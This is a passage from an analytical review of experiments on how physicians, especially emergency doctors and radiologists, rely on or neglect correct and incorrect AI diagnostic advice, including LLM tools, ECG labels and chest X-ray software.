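In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues measured how clinicians performed with and without AI. The participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term lung disease) was the cause. The vignettes included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. Each clinician assessed two vignettes without AI and then six with it. In some of the six, the predictions came from a systematically biased model, one that errs in a consistent direction instead of at random. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians also saw an explanation of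 each prediction and 231 did not.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the resulting accuracy:

| Advice | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
| Standard AI prediction | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Systematically biased prediction | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The clinicians did worse with biased advice than they had done alone, so the advice misled them. When the advice came without explanations, they scored 14.2 points lower with biased advice than with standard advice. Biased advice had lowered their scores by 11.3 points from what they scored alone, and standard advice had raised them by the other 2.9. The gap in the Pakistani trial may split differently between harm and missed help, because its physicians used a different kind of tool on different cases.

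Explanations recovered 2.2 of the 11.3 lost points, a difference that was not statistically significant. They are meant to show clinicians when a model is relying on the wrong information, but two-thirds of the participants had not known that AI models could be systematically biased against particular groups of patients, so many may not have known what to look for. In an editorial quoted by AuntMinnieEurope, Rohan Khera of Yale University and his co-authors expected time pressure to make such errors worse in practice. They also pointed out that the same deference benefits patients when the model is accurate.

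*Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* describes a small Japanese trial that also had a comparison group without advice, and its result is much weaker. In the trial, 22 physicians at Dokkyo Medical University read 16 vignettes based on real patients, and half of them also received an AI program's ten most likely diagnoses. The list omitted the correct diagnosis in eight vignettes. The conditions included heart failure, a collapsed lung, an inflamed heart muscle and a recent heart attack, so the cases are closer to emergency work than those in most such experiments.

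When the AI's list lacked the right diagnosis, physicians who had the list were correct in 27 of 88 answers (30.7%), compared with 34 of 88 (38.6%) for those without it. When the list included the right diagnosis, physicians with it were correct in 84.1% of answers and those without it in 72.7%. Both differences are in the expected direction, but *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* reports that neither was statistically significant. With so few physicians, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. A list of ten diagnoses may also be easier to resist than a single confident answer, because the reader still has to choose among them.

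### Labels that outlast the evidence

In all these experiments physicians saw each case once and never learned the outcome. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors notice a bad tool after a while when they do learn outcomes. Its two experiments had 105 and 118 participants, recruited online, who said they were working doctors, and concerned treatment rather than diagnosis. Participants decided whether to give an unproven drug to each of 60 fictitious patients with "Lyndsay syndrome", an invented disease, and immediately learned whether that patient had recovered. An AI system had labelled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity.

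The labels did not predict how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. Participants nevertheless gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and only 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was 50 for both groups. Their average rating for the low-sensitivity group was 51, which was almost exactly right, but the favourable label inflated their average rating for the highly sensitive group to 69.5.

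The labels helped create the evidence that seemed to support them. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 14 of the 30 others, only because more of them got the drug. A doctor who counted recoveries without allowing for treatment would conclude that the AI was right. A "low risk" label in an emergency department could have a similar effect. If physicians order fewer tests for patients with the label, they will find less disease among them, and the label will look more accurate than it is. Emergency physicians are also less likely to notice this, because they often do not hear what happened to a patient after discharge.

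In the second experiment the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Recoveries were now equally common in both groups, so counting them would have shown that the labels were wrong. Participants still treated 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated the drug at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second. They seem to have credited the drug with the recoveries that followed it and paid too little attention to the patients who got better untreated.

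It is unclear how much of this is automation bias. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in members of the public, in a study that did not attribute the classification to an AI. The new experiments also had no group that believed a colleague had assigned the labels. Participants' attitudes to AI and their trust in this system made no significant difference to how often they gave the drug, so any official-looking label might have had the same effect. The instructions also gave no information about whether anyone had validated the system. A doctor who knew nothing else about the patients had reason to follow the labels at the start, but the final rating, after 60 results, is harder to defend.

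Because the disease in the Lyndsay experiments was invented, physicians also couldn't use their medical knowledge, which is their main advantage over laypeople. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes a study of almost 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, who used an AI dermatology tool that explained its reasoning. Wrong explanations had much less influence on people with more clinical training, though they still had some. Medical knowledge can protect physicians from wrong advice when it applies to the case.

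### Adopting good advice and resisting bad advice

An average score cannot show whether physicians rely on a tool appropriately, because it combines the errors they avoided with the errors they adopted from the tool. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used two rates to separate these effects. Relative AI reliance is how often physicians switched to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. Ideally both would be 100%. A physician who always copied the AI would score 100% on the first and zero on the second.

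The study involved 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the answer of CORA, an LLM system that searches medical texts and displays the passages it relied on. The physicians judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then revise their own. The researchers planted no errors, but CORA made some of its own, and the invitation did not mention this. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply the following breakdown of the 736 decisions:

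| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right at first | 473 | 48 |
| Physician wrong at first | 171 | 44 |

Physicians adopted CORA's answer in 110 of the 171 decisions (64.3%) where it would have corrected them. They kept their own answer in 31 of the 48 decisions (64.6%) where CORA would have misled them. Chanda and colleagues conclude that this was discriminating reliance and not automation bias, which they say would push the second rate towards zero. That is a very strict test for automation bias, because a physician who resists most wrong advice can still give some of it too much weight.

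Yet judging by the same counts, these physicians would have done better to trust CORA more. In the 219 disagreements where one side was right, the physicians ended with the right answer 141 times. They would have been right 171 times if they had always deferred to CORA. They lost 61 correct answers by refusing good advice and 17 by accepting bad advice. Trusting CORA more is clearly worthwhile for multiple-choice questions, but for an emergency physician it depends on what the 17 errors are, because one missed heart attack can do more harm than many unnecessary tests.

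Physicians were more likely to follow CORA's advice, right or wrong, when they thought the passages it displayed supported its answer. When they thought that no passage supported a wrong answer, they kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 decisions (92%), compared with 8 of 23 (34.8%) when they thought that at least one did. They adopted good advice 76.9% of the time when it appeared to have support and 34% when it did not. A passage can be about the right disease or drug without establishing the answer, and the physicians did not reliably notice the difference. Unlike people who accept a machine's output unread, they were checking something, but a physician can confirm that a guideline on panic attacks matches a chatbot's diagnosis of a panic attack without reconsidering why the patient fainted.

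The fall from 92% to 34.8% is based on 48 decisions, and how well supported an answer seemed was not randomized. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have judged the passages generously because they already found the answer convincing. The study also had no group that took a second look at each question without CORA's help. This matters a little because physicians changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, and CORA had agreed with the right answer in six of those cases (a figure obtained by subtraction). Randomly attaching good, irrelevant or contradictory passages to right and wrong answers would show how much the citations themselves contribute.

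### Good advice that physicians leave unused

In a randomised trial conducted in 2023, access to GPT-4 did not make physicians nearly as accurate as GPT-4 alone, as it would have if they routinely deferred to it. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial, in which 50 US physicians (26 attendings and 24 residents) had an hour for up to six difficult cases based on real patients. Both groups could use their normal reference sources, and one also had GPT-4. The diagnostic scores, which Brodeur and colleagues reused, were 92% for GPT-4 alone, 76% for physicians with it and 74% for those without. The adjusted difference between the two groups of physicians was 2 points, with a confidence interval from 4 points worse to 8 points better with GPT-4.

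Goh and colleagues recovered 22 of the 25 transcripts, and all of those physicians had used the chatbot. They may have asked it poor questions. The researchers had refined their own prompt over several rounds and gave GPT-4 the full case, whereas the physicians improvised their prompts. Part of the gap may also reflect the scoring, which gives points for setting out the evidence for and against each diagnosis, a task that an LLM does more thoroughly than a doctor with an hour for six cases. The model's 92% score comes from only three runs, so its 16-point lead over the physicians without GPT-4 has a confidence interval of 2 to 30 points.

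Even so, the trial is good evidence that physicians did not simply defer to GPT-4, because copying its answers would have given them scores far above 76%. It does not show what they did when GPT-4 was wrong, so it does not contradict the Pakistani result, which used the same style of scoring. The trials also differed in how they presented the advice. Physicians in Pakistan could open a finished recommendation for each case, while the Americans had to get one by questioning a chatbot, and a finished answer is easier to adopt, whether it is right or wrong.

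Later studies with newer models have found more benefit, but physicians still neglected some of the AI's advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* discusses the 2024 trial alongside a later one in which GPT-4 helped physicians modestly, and suggests that the benefit may be larger when physicians have training or the software is built for joint work. In *First, do NOHARM*, since updated with newer models, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) asked 101 board-certified US generalists to write management plans for cases that real physicians had sent to specialists for advice. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the plans, but the physicians often left out valuable suggestions from the model and still scored below many AI systems working alone. Plans that included those suggestions would have scored higher than both the physicians' own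 plans and the model's advice. Physicians who used the chatbot averaged fewer than two exchanges with it per case.

According to Medical Economics, an essay published in JAMA in August 2026 argues that where AI alone consistently outperforms physicians alone, it also outperforms physicians working with AI. The dermatology results fit this claim, since CORA was right in 87.5% of decisions and physicians who had seen its answers were right in 82.6%. The claim fits the management plans less well, because physicians also had something to add there.

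Ahn, Park and colleagues ran the only trial here that required recent experience in an emergency department. For *Impact of an Evidence-Based Large Language Model (LLM) Diagnostic Decision Support System* (2025), they recruited 118 physicians in Korea who had worked in one within the last three years, about 45 of whom specialised in emergency medicine. The physicians diagnosed three written cases in which a chronic illness (kidney disease, COPD or Crohn's disease) had suddenly worsened. One group saw an AI tool's suggestions with its reasons, another saw only the suggestions, and a third had no AI.

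Physicians with the tool agreed with its diagnoses much more often than physicians without it. Their own diagnoses were rated only slightly more appropriate, averaging 4.07 out of 5 compared with 3.99, a difference that was just statistically significant. Faculty reviewers had found all the tool's suggestions either in line with guidelines or clinically valid. The trial therefore shows that emergency clinicians will move towards a machine's answer, but not whether they would do so when it is wrong. Ahn and colleagues also chose the three conditions from those the tool already covered. Two of them list AVOMD, the company that makes the tool, among their affiliations, and AVOMD did not allow the team to publish further technical details.

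### From written cases to the emergency department

Half of the cases in the Pakistani and Japanese trials came with wrong advice, and in the Lyndsay experiments the labels carried no information. Real tools are wrong less often. CORA was wrong in 12.5% of decisions, and Wu and colleagues found that recommendations from 20 LLMs and four specialised clinical tools could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Sánchez makes a similar objection to a mammography experiment in which 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong.

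The total harm that a tool does depends on how often it is wrong as well as on how far each error misleads physicians. The accuracy figures that AuntMinnieEurope reports allow a rough calculation. Without explanations, standard advice raised accuracy by 2.9 points and biased advice lowered it by 11.3. If *p* is the share of cases with misleading advice, the tool breaks even when:

2.9 × (1 − *p*) = 11.3 × *p*

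This gives a *p* of about 20%. With explanations, where the gain was 4.4 points and the loss 9.1, the figure is about 33%. A tool that misled physicians less often than this would improve their average accuracy, even though they deferred to its mistakes. The calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which they are not, and assumes that clinicians would respond to each error as they did in the experiment. They might respond worse if errors were rarer. Seeing a wrong suggestion in every second case can make people suspicious, but they may stop checking if only one in fifty is wrong. Experiments that plant many errors could therefore exaggerate the total harm while understating how likely physicians are to accept a rare error.

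Researchers also choose which cases get wrong advice, whereas real errors tend to fall on difficult cases. Physicians' unaided answers were right 73% of the time when CORA was right, but only 52% when it was wrong. In the Japanese trial, physicians without the list correctly diagnosed 72.7% of the cases that the program got right and 38.6% of those it got wrong. Many physicians would have misdiagnosed the hard cases anyway, so wrong advice on those cases has fewer correct diagnoses to change. Deliberately wrong advice on a case that most physicians would solve can therefore mislead more of them than a typical real error could.

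The planted errors also differ in kind from the severe errors that Wu and colleagues counted, more than 80% of which were omissions, where the system failed to recommend something the patient needed. An attentive physician can disagree with a wrong diagnosis on the screen, but has nothing to disagree with in a list of sensible next steps that leaves out a troponin test. Such a list is closer to the false reassurance that matters in an emergency department, so experiments built around a conspicuous wrong answer may be testing the easier problem.

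None of the experiments with wrong advice set out to recruit emergency physicians, and the American GPT-4 trial included only five. It is unclear whether emergency physicians would be more or less likely than other physicians to accept wrong advice. They are used to working with limited information, which might make them more skeptical, but the pressure of a crowded department might have the opposite effect.

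Written cases also miss the errors that come from not looking for a sign, because the important findings are already on the page. A simulation can capture these errors better. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, physicians assessed six simulated intensive care patients with sepsis by examining a manikin and reviewing its data. The AI's treatment advice was safe in some cases and unsafe in others. However, the physicians had to prescribe fluids and blood pressure drugs, and did not have to decide whether to test or discharge anyone.

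These experiments usually measured whether physicians reached the right diagnosis, which is only loosely connected to whether they ordered the right workup. A physician who wrongly diagnoses a panic attack may still order a D-dimer test to be safe, and the patient comes to no harm. Putting pulmonary embolism first on the list still fails the patient if no test follows. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that trust, reliance and performance on the AI's own task often fail to capture when decision support is useful to clinicians. The wrong advice was also not necessarily reassuring, since a physician who mistook pneumonia for heart failure in a patient who could barely breathe would not send that patient home.

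Some of the missing information may already exist. The trials in Pakistan and the United States both gave points for next steps, including further tests, but combined them with points for diagnoses and reasoning in a single score. If the researchers published the next-step scores separately for cases where the wrong advice pointed away from a dangerous disease, those scores would come much closer than the totals to showing whether reassurance leads physicians to investigate less.

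## Reader studies of ECGs and images that the machine calls normal

Physicians have to pick out the important findings on an ECG or X-ray themselves, whereas written cases state them. Reader studies test how a computer's reading affects this by having physicians interpret the same tracings or images with and without it. If a radiologist spots a tumour when working alone but misses it when the computer labels the film "normal", the label is the most likely reason.

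The computer can miss disease by reading an image as normal when disease is present (a false negative), or raise a false alarm by reporting disease that is absent. A physician who accepts a miss may stop testing too early, and one who accepts a false alarm may order a needless test. Many studies report only overall accuracy, which combines both kinds of error, although only misses are directly relevant to false reassurance.

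### "Normal" ECGs at triage

Schwartz and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians accepted the computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, the mistake led to unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm and prevent clots. These errors were false alarms, not abnormal ECGs that the computer called normal.

In 2003, Tsai and colleagues had internal medicine residents read ECGs with and without the computer's interpretation, and the residents agreed with its mistakes much more often when they could see them. In a 2018 experiment, Bond and colleagues found that a wrong automated diagnosis sharply reduced the accuracy of both cardiology trainees and other doctors. Wrong readings include false reports of disease as well as missed disease, so a fall in overall accuracy does not show how often doctors accept a false "normal".

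Emergency physicians often interrupt their care of one patient to read another patient's triage ECG. In 2017, Hughes and colleagues argued that physicians might safely avoid these interruptions when the computer labels the ECG normal, because such ECGs rarely show anything that would change care at triage. Critics objected, and later case series described patients who had a blocked coronary artery despite a "normal" reading.

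Hughes and the critics can both be right about the facts. Suppose, in an invented example, that 10,000 people have a triage ECG and 50 of them have a blocked artery. The computer reads 4,000 tracings as normal, including those of five of the 50. This supports Hughes, because about 99.9% of patients with a "normal" reading have no blocked artery. It also supports the critics, because one in ten patients with a blocked artery gets a "normal" reading.

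Case series start from patients with blocked arteries, so they do not show how many other "normal" tracings were harmless. A survey of triage ECGs can measure this, but it has to be very large. If researchers check 200 "normal" tracings and find no blocked artery, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, which is 12 times the rate in the example (the upper 95% limit is roughly 3 divided by the number checked).

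Looking at an ECG takes seconds and uses no radiation, so even a very small chance of a blocked artery may justify it. The main drawback is the interruption, which can cause mistakes with other patients. But the look only helps if the physician sees what the computer missed. A physician who reads "normal" at the top of the page and then glances at the tracing may simply agree rather than give a real second opinion.

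### Cancers labelled "normal"

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) measured false reassurance separately from false alarms. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart. Half of the films showed biopsy-confirmed lung cancer. The radiologists were also asked whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan.

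In the first session, the radiologists worked without AI. In the other three, each film was labeled "normal" or "abnormal", and the experimenter read the label aloud. The radiologists believed that the labels came from AI programs, but one of the researchers had chosen them. Twelve labels were wrong, with four cancers labeled "normal" and eight clear films labeled "abnormal". One radiologist suspected the real purpose of the study, so the analysis covers the other five. The table gives their errors on the 12 mislabeled films.

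| Session | Cancers missed (label "normal") | False alarms (label "abnormal") |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept in the patient's file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with a box around suspicious areas | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The radiologists almost never missed these four cancers when working alone, but they failed to recommend a scan in a fifth to a third of readings when the label was "normal". All three increases were statistically significant, but each figure for missed cancers is based on only 20 readings (five radiologists and four films). The 95% confidence interval for the 33.0% is 21.5% to 46.9%.

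The 2.7% also means that these cancers were easy to see, whereas real software tends to make errors on harder cases. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a "normal" label can make a radiologist miss a visible tumour, but it may exaggerate how often this happens in practice.

An older mammography experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, described by Bernstein and colleagues, used harder cases. When the software missed a cancer, 21% of readers who had the software indicated that cancer was present, compared with 46% of readers without it. The two groups were different people, so some of the gap could reflect differences in skill. But together the two studies suggest that misses by the software can mislead readers about both obvious and subtle cancers.

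It might still have been reasonable to trust the labels. They were right on 78 of the 90 films, and a "normal" label had a likelihood ratio of about 0.11, which is strong evidence against cancer. But half of the films showed cancer, so even among the 41 labelled "normal", four (about 10%) did. If only 1% of films showed cancer, the same label would leave a risk of about 0.1%. A radiologist who relied on a "normal" label as much as in everyday practice would therefore have relied on it too much here. The radiologists did not know the true proportion, although Bernstein and colleagues had told them that the patients were smokers aged 55 to 75 and that the set contained more disease than usual.

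The differences between the three AI sessions are less certain. Radiologists raised fewer false alarms when they believed nobody would keep the AI's result, perhaps because there would be no record of their disagreement (a legal worry that Bernstein later studied with mock jurors). The fall in missed cancers, from 33.0% to 26.7%, was not significant.

They also missed fewer cancers in the session with boxes than in the other session where the AI's result went into the file. This is surprising, since the boxes appeared only on films labelled "abnormal" and so never marked these four cancers. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved the readers effort on other films, which left them more attention for these four. But the session with boxes always came last, so practice or growing suspicion of the labels could also explain the improvement.

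*Artificial intelligence-supported lung cancer detection by multi-institutional readers with multi-vendor chest radiographs* concludes that a commercial program helped physicians detect lung cancer, although the program missed some cancers. In one case, a physician correctly identified a cancer and then withdrew the diagnosis because the program had missed it. In other cases, the program's correct mark led physicians to a cancer they had overlooked.

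### Whether the source or the reader's experience matters

Physicians might defer to a wrong reading because it comes from a machine, or they might defer to wrong advice from any source. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, tested this with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician diagnosed eight chest X-rays, each with a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had prepared all the suggestions, and two of the eight were wrong. Some physicians were told that the advice came from an AI system, and the others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

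Both groups of physicians did much worse with wrong advice than with correct advice, but the supposed source of the advice did not significantly affect their accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, but this did not keep them from following it. The result suggests that the physicians tended to agree with advice or anchor on it in general, and gives little support to the idea that they placed special trust in machines.

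Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, wrongly cite Gaube and colleagues as showing that an AI label by itself made physicians less accurate when the advice was wrong. In Gaube and colleagues' study, accuracy did not differ significantly by the source of the advice.

About 42% of the internal and emergency physicians misdiagnosed both of their cases with wrong advice, and 17% diagnosed both correctly. Among the radiologists, 28% misdiagnosed both and 28% diagnosed both correctly. Internal and emergency physicians therefore made the wrong diagnosis in about 62% of these cases, and radiologists in about 50%.

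Gaube and colleagues call the physicians who got both cases wrong "susceptible", but two cases are too few to show that these physicians are more prone to error than the others. If every internal and emergency physician had the same 62% chance of error in each case, about 39% would get both wrong by chance, close to the 42% observed. None of the personal characteristics measured significantly predicted which physicians got both cases wrong.

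The study had no group without advice, so it can't show how many of the errors the advice caused. Its main results also combine misses with false alarms, and emergency physicians with internists. Wrong advice made an especially large difference on two films that showed disease where readers often miss it, behind the heart and at the top of the lungs. Wrong advice may do the most harm when it gives a physician no reason to look in such places.

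Experience in reading images gives some protection against automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) ran the mammography experiment that Sánchez criticises for its large share of wrong suggestions. Radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious each mammogram looked. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

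These falls are striking, but they compare readings made with wrong suggestions to readings made with correct ones, not to unaided readings. They also don't show how much of the harm would have come from missed cancers, because ratings that exaggerated the danger also counted as wrong. A rating that is wrong by one step on the scale does not always change the patient's care.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, found that experience had a similar effect when the advice came from an LLM. The residents chose the right management for 84.0% of breast images when the LLM's risk estimate was correct and 67.3% when it was wrong. Diagnostic accuracy fell significantly among early-stage residents but remained stable among advanced ones. The study's sample case is a false alarm, in which the LLM assigned an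 intermediate risk to a harmless finding.

Many emergency physicians have years of clinical experience but much less experience than radiologists at reading images. On this evidence, they may be more easily misled than radiologists by a wrong AI reading, and seniority in the emergency department may not protect them much. They may also gain more from correct advice. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* tested only correct advice and found that it helped physicians who were not radiologists considerably.

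### Emergency doctors using real software

The Medical Republic's *AI boosts emergency doctors' accuracy on chest x-rays* reports a Macquarie University study in which 200 emergency doctors assessed 18 simulated patients with and without an AI tool that can identify up to 124 findings on a chest X-ray. With the tool, diagnostic accuracy improved by 5.9% and decisions about care by 3.2%. Accuracy improved most among senior resident medical officers, by 11.8%, or roughly one misdiagnosis avoided for every nine patients.

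The project ran from July 2022 to April 2023, according to Macquarie University, so the software is several years old. The Digital Health Cooperative Research Centre funded the study and describes Harrison.ai, the company behind the tool, as its partner. Harrison.ai's chief clinical officer called the study "independent evidence", which somewhat overstates its independence.

An average gain in accuracy can hide a serious loss on films where the tool misses a finding. Cırıl and colleagues note that the effect in the Macquarie study was not always beneficial. Measuring false reassurance requires comparing doctors' accuracy with and without AI on the films where the tool missed a finding.

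The Macquarie cases also included patients with normal X-rays who had a pulmonary embolism (PE), which often does not show on a plain film. Software that finds nothing on such a film has read it correctly, but a physician who takes the result as strong evidence against PE will be falsely reassured. Even perfectly accurate software would not remove this risk, because the error is in what the physician concludes from the film.

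Cırıl and colleagues studied what emergency doctors do after they see an AI reading of a chest X-ray for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air leaks into the space around the lung. The 231 participants, about half of them general practitioners working in Turkish emergency departments, each read 20 X-rays, half of which showed a collapsed lung. They first said whether they saw one, then viewed the same X-ray with the software's output and said whether they would order a chest CT. The software drew a box around any collapse it suspected and left the X-ray unmarked if it found none.

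With the software, the share of responses in favour of CT rose from 8.1% to 26.7%, although Cırıl and colleagues had expected it to reduce CT orders. The share rose by 31.6 percentage points for films with a collapsed lung and by 5.7 points for films without one. When the collapse was subtle, participants initially ruled it out in 339 responses but then ordered a CT in 211 of these (62.2%), so the AI prompted many doctors to investigate a finding they had missed.

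The size of the overall rise is unreliable because the two questions measured different things. A doctor who initially saw a collapsed lung could only answer "yes", which the study counted as not ordering a CT, even if they would have ordered one. The answers to the two questions were inconsistent in 30.2% of cases. Excluding those cases, the share in favour of CT rose only from 11.5% to 16.7%, and the increase for clear films disappeared.

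Cırıl and colleagues also used only films that the software had read correctly, so their study can't show whether doctors would overlook a collapsed lung because the software had not marked it. Participants didn't always follow the software's correct advice. In 128 of the 339 responses in which they had ruled out a subtle collapse, they still did not order a CT after the software marked it.

The study comes closest to testing reassurance in the responses to clear films. In 164 of them, the doctor was unsure at first and wanted a CT. After the software correctly marked nothing, doctors dropped the CT in 57 of these cases, about a third, and kept it in 107. The awkward answer options make this figure uncertain too, but it is not evidence that doctors automatically stop testing when the machine finds nothing.

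An unmarked film should reassure a doctor more with some products than with others. Cırıl and colleagues cite a comparison by Plesner and colleagues of four commercial tools, which detected between 9% and 86% of small collapsed lungs. If a tool hardly ever raises a false alarm, the likelihood ratio of an unmarked film is about 0.14 at the top of that range, which is fairly strong evidence against a small collapse, and 0.91 at the bottom, which is almost no evidence. A doctor who responds correctly to unmarked films at one hospital could therefore be wrong to respond the same way at another that uses a different tool.

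How much a physician adds to the software also depends on the disease. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* compared an emergency physician with the software that Cırıl and colleagues used. The software contributed most to finding collapsed lungs, lung nodules and masses, and broken ribs. The physician was more often the only one to detect fluid in the lungs, areas of lung that had not fully expanded, and other cloudy patches. The study had only one physician, so the exact pattern may not generalise. But a physician who treated every unmarked film as normal would miss findings that people can see and the software cannot.

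EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* reports a Technical University of Munich study of four commercial AI tools. Most radiologists became more confident with AI, but none of the tools consistently made them more accurate, and some led to more false positives.

### How radiologists can underweight AI and still be misled

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that physicians trust AI too little. In the study, 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI displayed a probability for each abnormality. The study measured accuracy as agreement with the average judgment of five experienced chest radiologists, not with a biopsy or CT.

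The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, their estimates moved closer to the AI's, but their average accuracy did not improve. Access to clinical history, which the AI did not use, reduced their average error by 4%.

Agarwal and colleagues explain the result with a model of how a radiologist combines the AI's prediction with their own reading:

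log(final odds) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + *d* × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

An ideal reader would have *b* and *d* both equal to 1, and would allow for any overlap between the AI's information and their own reading. Agarwal and colleagues define automation bias as *b* greater than *d*, meaning that the reader gives the AI too much weight relative to their own reading. They call the opposite automation neglect. The best-fitting version of the model had *d* close to 1 and a smaller *b*, so on average the radiologists showed automation neglect.

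This result need not contradict Bernstein and colleagues, because the two studies measure different things. Bernstein's figures measure how many errors a wrong label causes. Agarwal's *b* measures whether readers respond to AI predictions as strongly as they should across all cases, most of which the AI may get right. A radiologist can respond too weakly in general and still respond enough to miss a cancer when the AI is wrong.

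Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 40% chance that a shadow is a tumour and recommends a CT whenever the chance is above 20% (these numbers are also invented). The AI reads the film as normal, with a likelihood ratio of 0.1. A radiologist who gives the AI full weight now puts the chance at about 6%, and one who gives it half weight puts it at about 17%, so neither recommends a CT. If the patient does have a tumour, both will count as misled by the AI in a reader study, even though the second radiologist gave it too little weight.

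So a miss after a wrong "normal" doesn't prove automation bias in Agarwal's sense, though it suggests bias more strongly when the radiologist's own evidence was strong. A radiologist who was 95% sure of a tumour would still be about 66% sure after giving the same AI reading full weight, and should recommend a scan. The radiologists in Bernstein's study almost always recommended a scan for the four cancers when they worked alone. Their later misses are therefore harder to explain as sensible deference to the AI, but the study didn't collect probabilities, so that explanation remains possible.

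Both patterns could also hold if readers count the same evidence twice. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent, although both came from the same film.

Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 10%, and the AI's "normal" result has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 across all films. But for films that already look fairly clear to the radiologist, the AI usually gives a "normal" result whether or not disease is present, so the ratio is 0.5 and the correct estimate is 5.3%. A radiologist who ignores the overlap and gives the 0.1 half weight arrives at 3.4%, and so is too reassured despite underweighting the AI.

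Agarwal and colleagues' results by type of case give less reason to worry about false reassurance than this example does. The AI's predictions improved radiologists' accuracy when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent. They reduced accuracy when the AI was uncertain, or when the radiologist was already confident that nothing was wrong. The errors by confident radiologists look more like false alarms, with the AI raising doubts about a clear film. But most films with a very low AI probability were presumably clear, so average accuracy on them could improve even if radiologists missed more disease in the few that were not.

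Radiologists also spent about 4% longer on each case when they had AI predictions, which counts against the idea that AI replaces a person's own search, at least for radiologists who know they are taking part in a study. They had seen 50 examples of the AI's output beforehand and knew that it used only the X-ray. Few emergency physicians are likely to receive that much preparation before they see a "normal" label.

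An emergency physician should probably give an AI reading more weight than a radiologist should, because the physician's own reading of the film is usually less reliable. A degree of deference that might be a bias in a radiologist might therefore be good judgment in an emergency physician. This applies only to interpreting the film, since the AI reading does not include the patient's history or the physical examination.

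Only studies of real patients can settle whether the software's misses do more harm than its correct readings do good. The best evidence on images comes from breast screening. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading.

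The trial also counted interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds and include cancers that the readers missed. If AI had often falsely reassured radiologists, these should have become more common. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, which met the trial's standard for being no worse. This is good evidence that reassurance from AI did not increase missed cancers overall in that programme, though it may have led radiologists to miss some individual cancers. Emergency care differs in that screening radiologists specialise in one kind of image and mostly see healthy women, while an emergency physician is deciding whether a patient who already has symptoms can go home.

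## Workload, fatigue and legal risk as influences on reliance

People who read scans in an experiment don't face a crowded waiting room or the risk of being sued over a missed tumour. Many writers on automation bias assume that the pressures of real practice make physicians rely on machines more. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, state that high workload, complex tasks and time limits make the bias more likely. They imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who follows a chest pain program's wrong advice because she believes the program is more accurate than the average cardiologist. They suggest that overruling it may feel to her like overruling a senior colleague on the phone.

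The story is plausible, but the evidence for the general claim is thinner than its popularity suggests.

### Where the claim comes from

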